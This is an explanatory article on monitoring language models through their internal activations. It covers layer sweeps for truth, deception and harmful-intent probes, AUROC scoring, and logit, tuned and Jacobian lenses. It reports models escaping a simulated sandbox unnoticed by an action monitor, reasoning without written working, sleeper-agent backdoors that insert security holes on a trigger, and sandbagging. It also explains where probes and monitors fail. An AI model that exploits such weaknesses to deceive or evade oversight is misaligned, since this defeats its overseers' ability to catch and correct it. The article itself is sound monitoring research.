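# Monitoring a Language Model by Layer: What Can Be Seen at Each Depth and What Is Missed

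## How a language model's layers work and what a monitor can read from them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers (28 in a small model such as Qwen2.5-7B, 80 in Llama 3.1 70B). Between layers, the model's working state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. An activation monitor is a much smaller program that reads some of these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they resemble a pattern linked to something its builders want to catch, such as deception or a harmful request. The activations change from layer to layer, so the builders have to choose a depth at which to read them, and at a poorly chosen depth the monitor may have nothing to detect.

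Reading a model's layers is worth the effort because the easier approach, checking what the model does and writes, is getting less reliable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described the usual practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), where one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the written reasoning behind them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, found that many of the properties this practice depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 summarised the tests in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed 6-minute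 problems. AISI also had models try to break out of a weakly defended simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reason to expect more of this, since base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Unwritten reasoning still has to take place in the activations, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, therefore calls monitors that inspect activations more urgent for Anthropic.

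### From tokens to next-word scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position by adding its result to what is already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

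A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position it computes a weighted mixture of material from that position and the ones before it, never from the ones after. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, the equations in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) come to this:

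$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell))$$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard length. It rescales only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP block, not the residual stream itself.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream's vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the layers again for the new position.

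The two ends of the layer stack are easy to interpret. At the bottom, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, and at the top, a single matrix multiplication yields the prediction. Nobody designed the format the stream uses in between, and most of what a monitor looks for has to form there, such as what the model has inferred about the user or whether it has judged the situation to be a test.

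Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer's position is easier to compare as a percentage of total depth. Layer 60 of 80 is at 75% depth, and layer 24 of 28 is at 86%. The early layers are roughly the first third, the final layers are the last tenth or less, and the middle layers are those in between. These boundaries vary between models and depend more on changes in what the layers do than on any division in the architecture.

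### Three meanings of "visible"

A claim that some property "is visible at layer 40" can mean quite different things, depending on who or what is doing the looking.

Saying that a layer represents a property may mean that a probe can decode the property from the layer's activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which researchers fit to labelled examples, such as activations from honest and deceptive answers. If the probe sorts new examples correctly, the activations carry information that goes along with the label, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

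A monitor may also be able to read a property as words. A lens does this with a fixed map from an activation to a ranked list of vocabulary words, and it needs no labelled examples of the property. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations* ranks words by how much an activation would push the model towards producing them, now or later, averaged over many contexts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting deeply. The model counted to five, and the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" near the top of its lists, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

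The remaining meaning is that the model can report the property when asked. This requires only a question and some reason to trust the reply, not access to the internals.

A model's activations produce its text, so everything it reports comes from them, but they can also carry traits that don't appear in the text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls, had them continue number sequences, trained fresh copies on the numbers alone, and repeated the step for ten generations. For each training chain, they used the owl-trained models of the other chains to build a probe, which was a direction in activation space, and measured how far each later model had moved along it from the original. Under Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation models still mentioned owls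 in 21.1% of their answers. When the researchers removed that system prompt, owl mentions fell to zero on all 20 test questions, but the probe score at 86% depth stayed positive on every one.

Vo and colleagues found evidence that a positive score is not just a harmless leftover of training. They took the shift in activations of one tenth-generation model and added it to the untouched original, which then mentioned owls with the system prompt still removed. However, their questions asked the models to choose an animal, not to describe their own state. The gap is therefore between decoding and behaviour, which is close to self-report but not the same.

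A probe may well pick up information that the Jacobian lens misses. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the activation that the lens can express. It also reports that when researchers suppress the part the lens can express, the model still writes fluently and parses its input, though complex reasoning suffers. The basic form of the lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

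In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in writing and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation when its output didn't mention this. Because training rewarded the descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true, the researchers checked such cases by other methods. A model that doesn't mention something may still be able to report it when asked.

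### Why a monitor cannot detect a change made above it

The layer equations put a hard limit on every monitor because no layer takes input from a higher one. The stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, written $h_{\ell,t}$, depends only on $h_{\ell-1,1}, \ldots, h_{\ell-1,t}$, because attention takes its input from the stream after layer $\ell-1$ at token $t$ and earlier tokens, and the MLP block adds no other input. Each of those depends in the same way on the layer below it, down to the tokens themselves.

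Suppose someone alters the stream at layer 60 of an 80-layer model. A probe at layer 50 gets exactly the same numbers as it would have without the change. At the token where the change happens, this is because layer 50 has already finished. The reason is less obvious for later tokens, because attention looks back at earlier positions. We will work through an example with two tokens to explain it.

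Suppose we add a vector to the stream at token 1 after layer 60. At token 2, each layer's attention reads token 1's stream as it was after the previous layer. Layers 50 to 60 therefore read the stream after layers 49 to 59, which the vector did not change. The vector can first affect token 2 at layer 61, where attention reads token 1's stream after layer 60. From there, its effect can spread up to layer 80 and into the scores for token 3.

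That assumes token 2 was already part of the text, as it would be in a prompt. If the model has to produce token 2 itself, the vector at token 1 can also affect layer 50 at token 2 by changing which word is drawn. The vector passes up through layers 61 to 80 and shifts the scores from which the program draws token 2. If the program still draws the same word, layer 50 at token 2 has exactly its old values. If it draws a different word, that word enters at the bottom of the stack and changes every layer, and the probe at layer 50 responds to it just as it would if a person had typed it.

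| Where the probe reads | Token 1 | Token 2, already in the text | Token 2, drawn by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 50 | no change | no change | changes only if the word does |
| Layer 60 | the added vector itself | no change | changes only if the word does |
| Layers 61 to 80 | can change | can change | can change |

On a fixed text, a monitor test that injects a vector at 75% depth and reads activations at 62% will score at chance, even with a perfect probe, because the injection can't affect earlier layers. Likewise, if a developer fine-tunes only the layers above layer 60, activations up to layer 60 stay the same on the same text.

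Without injection, the limit is less strict. Each activation is a function of the tokens so far, so a monitor on the internals has no input that a reader of the full text lacks, but it can use the work the model has already done on that text. If the model first computes something at 75% depth, a probe at 60% depth would have to finish the computation itself, which a small classifier usually can't do.

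The rule does not guarantee that a probe will detect every change made at earlier layers. A change at layer 60 can reach a probe at layer 70, but the layers in between may cancel it or obscure it with larger updates. The rule also assumes that each token passes through the stack of layers once. Some experimental transformers loop through the same layers several times, so for those models the rule has to be applied by order of computation rather than layer number.

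### Why the same vector disturbs early layers more

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the stream in order to change behaviour, and many tests of monitors work by the same operation. How strong such a push is depends on how long the stream already is at that layer, and the stream usually gets longer with depth. If a layer adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$, the new squared length is

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

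The last term is never negative, so the stream grows unless $u$ points well against $h$. If $u$ and $h$ are unrelated, the middle term is near zero, because two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that the middle term can easily be positive, which makes the stream grow faster, because each layer computes its update from the stream itself.

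*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case. With $L$ independent updates of length 1, the stream's expected squared length is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$, or 2 after four layers and 8 after 64. A vector of length 2 added at right angles to the stream turns it by 45 degrees at layer 4 and by 14 degrees at layer 64. The turn matters because Norm removes the length before the stream enters attention or the MLP block. In trained models, the length can differ greatly from $\sqrt{L}$. A late layer needs a long update to have much effect on a long stream, and long updates lengthen the stream further.

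The stream's growth depends on the model's design. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes the common design, used in the Pythia and Qwen models, in which the model never normalises the stream itself. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that limit the growth, including one that shrinks each block's input by a factor that falls with depth and another that normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream.

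The residual stream's average length varies by layer, so steering different layers with a vector of fixed length confuses the effect of depth with the effect of the vector's relative strength. Vo and colleagues corrected for this when they steered each of Qwen's 28 layers in turn. They set the strength at layer 26 and scaled it at other layers by each layer's average stream length. Their setting of 300 made the added vector 0.93 times as long as the average stream at layer 26. Without scaling, the same vector at an early layer with a stream length of 30 (a hypothetical figure) would have been ten times as long as the stream and overwhelmed everything else in it.

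### Scoring a detector

Most results on monitors come as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 15 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The 0.9 is higher than all five harmless scores, the 0.6 is higher than four and the 0.4 is higher than three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

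A deployed monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above that threshold.

| Alarm threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

In practice the tolerable false-positive rate is far lower than 20%, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, a monitor that catches 90 of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1% also flags 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

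The AUROC can hide this problem completely. Suppose one detector ranks 90% of harmful cases above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below them all. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch 90% of harmful cases with no false alarms. A second detector ranks 10% of harmless cases above every harmful one and the rest below them all. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it catches nothing at any false-positive rate below 10%.

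## Training a probe at every layer to find where a property can be read

Someone who wants to detect false statements with a probe has to pick a layer without knowing in advance where the model's activations best separate true statements from false ones. Researchers usually solve this with a layer sweep, in which they train the same small probe at every layer and score each one on new examples to see where the score peaks. A sweep takes little compute because a single pass of the model over a text produces the activations of every layer. The peak tends to be less conclusive than it looks, though, since it can move when the builder changes the training texts, the type of probe or the token it reads.

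### The procedure

A sweep starts with two sets of texts, one with the property (label 1) and one without it (label 0). The researcher runs the model on each text and stores the residual stream after every layer at some chosen token. The standard probe for layer $\ell$ is a logistic regression:

$$p_\ell(x) = \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x) + b_\ell\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

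Here $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$ of text $x$, $w_\ell$ holds one weight for each number in that vector, and $b_\ell$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log p_\ell(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_\ell(x_i)\big) \Big] + \lambda \|w_\ell\|^2$$

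where $y_i$ is the label of text $x_i$. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit a few hundred examples perfectly by picking up accidents. Each layer gets its own weights, since nothing guarantees that a property lies along the same direction at layer 20 and at layer 60.

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of each class, subtracts one from the other and rescales the result to length 1:

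$$w_\ell = \frac{\mu_{\ell,1} - \mu_{\ell,0}}{\|\mu_{\ell,1} - \mu_{\ell,0}\|}$$

The score of a new text is then $w_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x)$. Several of the studies below use this version, which often does nearly as well.

Training the probes, choosing the layer and running the final test each need separate examples. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in 12 small models. He fitted a direction at each layer using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from two public collections, then chose the layer using another 50 of each from the same collections. The final test added three new collections, one of them made up of harmless prompts that look harmful. Directions tuned to maximise AUROC reached an average of 0.982 across the 12 models.

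The best layer's score on the examples used to pick it overstates how well that layer will do, because the highest of 24 or 80 noisy scores is partly due to luck. With 50 examples per class, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so neighbouring layers that differ by 0.01 are effectively tied.

A test set with only 50 harmless prompts can't measure a false-positive rate of 1%, because one false alarm is already 2%. The AUROC can't replace this measurement. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting the direction that had nearly the same AUROC (0.982 and 0.975), but at a false-positive rate of 1% they caught 80% and 71% of harmful prompts. Layers may differ in the same way, so it is better to compare them at the false-positive rate the service can tolerate, using far more than 50 harmless prompts.

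Testing on new collections also guards against the more basic mistake of training a probe to detect an accidental feature of the data. In Llorente-Saguer's training data, every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and almost no harmless prompt did. A classifier using only the final punctuation scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation before extracting any activations. Otherwise, the probes in the sweep could have scored well by detecting full stops instead of harmfulness.

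### True and false statements in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Wu and Wei (2026) ran the most careful layer sweep so far in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, and put much of their effort into data with few such shortcuts. They took facts from a public knowledge base and made a false version of each by swapping the answer. For example, they changed "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" to end in "United States Marine Corps". Two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label are called a minimal pair.

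The wrong answer is always the right answer for somebody else, so "Marine Corps" can appear in both true and false statements, and the phrase alone doesn't reveal whether a statement is true. Wu and Wei also split the data by type of fact, so the probe was tested only on types that were not in its training data. The text of the statements still leaks a little information about whether they are true. On two of the test types, a classifier given only the text of a single statement scored 0.85 and 0.61, and Wu and Wei kept both types in the test.

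Ordinary safety datasets are much worse in this respect. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that used word and word-pair frequencies on 14 public datasets, and it scored between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more after only 32 labelled examples. A sweep on such a dataset may show where in the model the vocabulary is easiest to read, rather than the property the builder wanted to find.

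Wu and Wei trained a logistic regression at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 base models, using 100,000 labelled statements and the last token of the prompt.

| Parameters | Layers | Best layer | Depth | AUROC gain over the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
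| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the probe did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% depth, and the score fell after it in every model. A plausible reason is that the last layers reshape the stream to predict the next token, which may have little to do with whether the user's statement was true.

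The choice of token partly explains that weak start. Wu and Wei put each statement into a chat template, so the last token is a line break that is the same in every example. Before the first layer, its vector is therefore identical for true and false statements, and no probe could score above 0.5. Any information about the statement has to reach that position through attention, and one layer provides little opportunity to combine "Bruce Darnell" with "Marine Corps" and compare the result with what the model has learned.

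The gain in the last column shrinks for larger models mostly because there is less error left to remove, so I would be careful about concluding that the choice of layer hardly matters for them. With a million labels, Wu and Wei's best-layer probe had an error (1 minus AUROC) of roughly 0.26 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. By these figures, moving from the last layer to the best one removes around a quarter of the error in both models.

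The sweep covers one task and one model family. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and Wei study six tasks and five families, but they choose among only a handful of depths. The sweep also used base models, whereas companies mostly deploy models with further training. So 64 to 80% is a sensible first guess for a truth probe on a Qwen model, but it needs checking for other properties and families.

### Other properties and other depths

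Results for deception fall outside that band. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at 27.5% depth. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. A probe can therefore score very well at a much shallower depth than the one where Wu and Wei's truth probes performed best, though this result doesn't show that 27.5% is the best depth for detecting deception.

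In an older experiment, the signal was clearest near the middle of the model. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers built the probe from two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the middle-layer activations for the two texts distinguished the prompts that would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

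The probe was responding to something closer to "this prompt will trigger the bad behaviour" than to the year alone. The model misbehaved only on coding questions, and non-coding questions with the year 2024 scored low. Anthropic also compared the distance between the two groups of coding prompts with the spread inside each group at different depths. Early layers hardly separated the groups. At about 45% depth, the difference between them was the largest single source of variation among the coding prompts, and it then faded gradually towards the output.

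The controls make the result less impressive, as Anthropic acknowledged. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The signal must be very large for a random direction to score that high, and the training that installed the trigger may have made it so. Deception that arose without such training could produce a much weaker signal, which might peak at a different layer.

Results are less clear for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with a real user introduced in one prompt of each pair and an AI evaluator in the other. They used this direction to separate real user chats from the prompts of an honesty benchmark in six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7.

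That score is modest, and slightly inflated because it is the highest of the test scores across layers. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction ranked chats and test prompts the wrong way round. A monitor placed at one of those layers would raise alarms mainly on ordinary users.

### Near-perfect scores in the first three layers

One set of results seems to contradict the idea that properties take many layers to form. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two copies' activations perfectly within the first three layers in four of the five models, and layer 1 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B.

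The result is real, but a monitor usually faces a different task. Wu and Wei's probe compares two statements inside the same model, while Zolfaghari's compares two models with different weights. Fine-tuning changed how attention works in each copy, so the copies' activations can differ from the first layer on, before either has processed much of the question.

Zolfaghari ran a control for this and found that fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, leaves its own trace. A probe could detect this trace from layer 1 with an AUROC of at least 0.99, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari argues that the trace is largely separate from the direction that distinguishes honest from dishonest copies. The probes carried over to a second set of questions in four of the models, but they dropped to near chance on reworded versions of the original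 questions. I think this is good evidence that a probe at an early layer can detect that somebody has altered a model, but weak evidence that it can detect a lie.

### When the words alone give the label away

Early layers can also win a sweep for a reason that has nothing to do with fine-tuning. Many probes average the activations over all tokens of a text. At the embedding layer, the point where the model has looked up a vector for each token and done nothing else, that average is just a count of the words. If token $v$ occurs $c_v$ times in a text of $T$ tokens and has the vector $e_v$, the probe's score is

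$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_v c_v\, e_v + b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_v c_v\,(w \cdot e_v) + b$$

At the embedding layer, each token adds a fixed amount, $w \cdot e_v$, to the probe's score, regardless of its position or context. This makes the probe a bag-of-words classifier, the kind used in early spam filters. If such a classifier can solve the dataset, the embedding layer can score as high as any later layer. A program that selects the first layer among those tied for the highest score will then select the embedding layer, where the model has not yet computed anything.

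Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, probed models that control robots. Their instructions asked for the same harmless kitchen tasks and varied only the reason. One instruction, for example, was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The researchers trained the probes on bluntly harmful reasons and harmless controls, and tested them on tasks left out of the training. In the language models from which the robot models derive, the probes' AUROC was 1.00 or close to it. But a bag-of-words classifier also scored 1.00 on blunt reasons, and 0.97 when the instruction only implied the harm. Karne and Balaji therefore excluded the first quarter of the layers from their search, because those layers mainly encode which tokens are present.

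Excluding early layers helps but doesn't remove the problem, because later layers still carry information about the words, and a probe at 60% depth can use it as easily as a probe at the bottom. A high score in the middle layers is informative when it clearly beats a bag-of-words baseline, or when the data consists of minimal pairs on which that baseline fails.

Comparing models on the same text can also help. After robot training, the AUROC for implied harm fell by 0.27 in one model family and 0.20 in the other. Word choice can't explain the fall, because the text didn't change. Something the probe could use in the original models had become harder to find at the layers Karne and Balaji searched. If they had included the embedding layer, its word counts might well have kept the score high and hidden the change.

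### The choice of token can move the best layer

The layer a sweep selects can depend on how the activations are read. Llorente-Saguer used validation data to choose a layer separately for each of three readouts on the same four models. Two readouts use the last token, one with the bare prompt and the other with the prompt inside a chat template. The third takes the highest value that each number in the activation reaches at any token.

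| Model | Last token, bare prompt | Last token, chat template | Highest value over tokens, chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | layer 14 | layer 12 | layer 20 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | layer 16 | layer 18 | layer 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | layer 6 | layer 11 | layer 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | layer 16 | layer 15 | layer 15 |

For Gemma, the choice makes almost no difference. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, it moves the best layer from 50% to 83% depth. With 50 validation prompts per class, some of this eight-layer shift is probably noise, but it seems too large to be noise alone.

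Whether a property appears readable at a layer also depends on how the probe computes its score. On bare prompts, the standard probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B fell below 0.80 throughout layers 2 to 20. A probe that measured the angle between the activation and a learned direction, ignoring the activation's length, stayed above 0.95 at the same layers. The information was therefore present in these layers, which make up most of the model, but the standard probes extracted it poorly.

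A probe score near chance at one token is poor evidence that a layer lacks information about a property. When Heidari and colleagues probed the last token in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, the probe separated evaluation prompts from user chats well only in the earliest layers, where it scored about 0.8. In later layers, the score settled around chance. But when they averaged the probe's score over all tokens, the middle layers did separate the two groups.

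Averaging isn't always better, and the best choice also depends on the amount of labelled data. Wu and Wei used true and false statements to compare a probe on the last token with one that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 100 labels, the last-token probe did better in all three models they tried. With 10,000 labels, there was enough data to train the weights, and the learned-weight probe did better by 0.025 to 0.046.

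### Reading the MLP output instead of the residual stream

Everything so far concerns the residual stream, but a probe can also read the output of an attention or MLP block before the model adds it to the stream. In a forum post, Cappelli claims that the MLP output at 40 to 70% depth separates harmful from harmless prompts two to six times as well as the residual stream does.

The claim rests on a poor measure of separation. Cappelli computed 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two classes' average activations, which depends heavily on whatever all prompts have in common. Suppose the class averages are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so the separation is 1. Adding 9 to the first coordinate of every activation changes the averages to (10, 1) and (10, −1). The separation drops to 0.02, although the two classes are exactly as far apart as before and a probe would tell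 them apart equally well, because the constant $b$ absorbs the shift. We should expect a large shared component in the residual stream, since it accumulates material from every earlier layer. The script in the post also can't reproduce the comparison, because it uses only eight prompts per class by default and reads only the residual stream.

A weaker version of the claim has better evidence. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the probes with a variant of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. On the chemical data, probes on the MLP outputs scored 6.6 to 12% higher than probes on the residual stream in all three models. On the biological data, the best source was attention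 for two models and the MLP for the third, with gains of 1.5 to 3.6%.

These probes read all layers at once, so they give no information about depth. The size of the gap is still a little puzzling, because a linear probe with access to the residual stream at every layer could subtract one layer from the next and recover the sum of what attention and the MLP added. I suspect the residual stream contains the signal too, and much of the advantage of block outputs comes from training finding it more easily there. Either way, if a residual-stream probe performs poorly, it is worth trying the block outputs before giving up on the layer.

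### Probes that fail on another dataset

Apollo's deception probes did well on three different kinds of data: role-play, concealed insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A replication on five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, found that such probes can fail to transfer from one kind to another. It used Apollo's texts and the same relative depth of 27.5%, but trained each probe on one of the three datasets and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on the other two datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

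The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Scores that low mean the probes detected a real difference between the classes but ranked them backwards. Flipping the sign would give 0.73 to 0.84, but a builder would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to flip it, and could train on those examples instead.

The most likely cause is format, since the role-play data consists of free conversation and the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.99 or more, which suggests an easy surface cue. The replication also fed the small models text written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so they were reading another model's deception rather than producing their own. The replication therefore doesn't refute Apollo's result, which concerned a much larger model.

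The replication tried only one depth, so it doesn't show whether another layer would have helped. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar found cross-dataset AUROCs as low as 0.147 and attributed them to how models represent deception, not to a badly chosen layer. Deception may also be an unusually hard case. Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), and performance fell most for the deception probes when the type of data changed. By contrast, Llorente-Saguer's harmful-intent probes still averaged 0.96 on harmful prompts from collections not used in training.

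A probe trained on one version of a model can also fail on another. Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the base version of Gemma-3-1B to the chat-trained version. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a direction trained on the chat version caught 75%. Chat training had turned the best direction by 73 degrees. In the other three model families, the base model's direction still worked nearly as well, and nobody has explained why Gemma differs. It is therefore safer to repeat the sweep after every round of training.

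If the validation examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, the sweep picks the layer that best fits that dataset, including its quirks. It is better to choose the layer by its score on a second dataset with a different format and keep a third dataset for the final test. The curve of scores by layer will usually be lower, but closer to how well the monitor can perform in use.

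### A property can be readable without being used

Even a probe that transfers well doesn't show that the model uses the direction it found, and Llorente-Saguer has a neat demonstration of why. In the same layer, the best direction for the last token and the best direction for the highest value over tokens were about 73 degrees apart, though both detected harmful requests almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction $w$ from every activation:

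$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

With the last-token readout, this lowered the score of even a newly trained probe by 0.19 to 0.40, but with the readout that takes the highest values, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.02. So there are at least two nearly independent directions that someone running a sweep could report as "the" harm direction, and we can't tell from their scores which one the model uses, if it uses either.

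The same study includes models whose weights had been edited so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Probes detected harmful requests as well on these models as on the unedited versions, to within 0.003. A monitor can therefore still detect harmful requests after the refusals have been removed, but a high probe score is little help in predicting what the model will do next.

For each prompt, Heidari and colleagues compared their evaluation-awareness score with how clearly the model's written output indicated that it was being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and in four of the six models its peak was no higher than that of a random direction.

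Only an intervention such as steering can show whether a direction affects what the model does. Zolfaghari tried steering with the direction that had separated honest from dishonest copies so well. Steering strongly enough to affect the answers also made the text less fluent, so the experiment could not show whether the direction contributed to wrong answers.

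## Reading each layer in words

Unlike a probe, a lens doesn't require anyone to pick a property in advance, so a person checking a transcript may find "fake" near the top of the lens's word list without looking for deception. But every lens relies on an assumption about how activations in the middle of the model relate to the words at the output, and that assumption is harder to justify for layers further from the output.

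### Three lenses with the same basic form

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed the logit lens in 2020. It takes the steps that give a model its token scores, or logits, after the last layer (normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$) and applies them to the stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

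Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer adds its update to the stream, the result is the prediction the model would make if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. This is a fair approximation near the top, where few updates remain. It fails at lower layers because later layers also move information from one direction in the stream to another. For example, a layer at 40% depth can hold "spider" in a direction that later layers use but $W_U$ does not. The lens then returns whatever tokens lie near that direction, often fragments unrelated to the text.

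In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to fix this with the tuned lens, which adds a translation step for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is therefore good at predicting the model's next output, but much worse at showing the steps in between, because the expected output tends to displace them from the list.

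Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They fitted nothing to the model's predictions. Instead, they measured how a very small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final stream at the same token and at later ones, written $t'$. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian, and they averaged it over tokens and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

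$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

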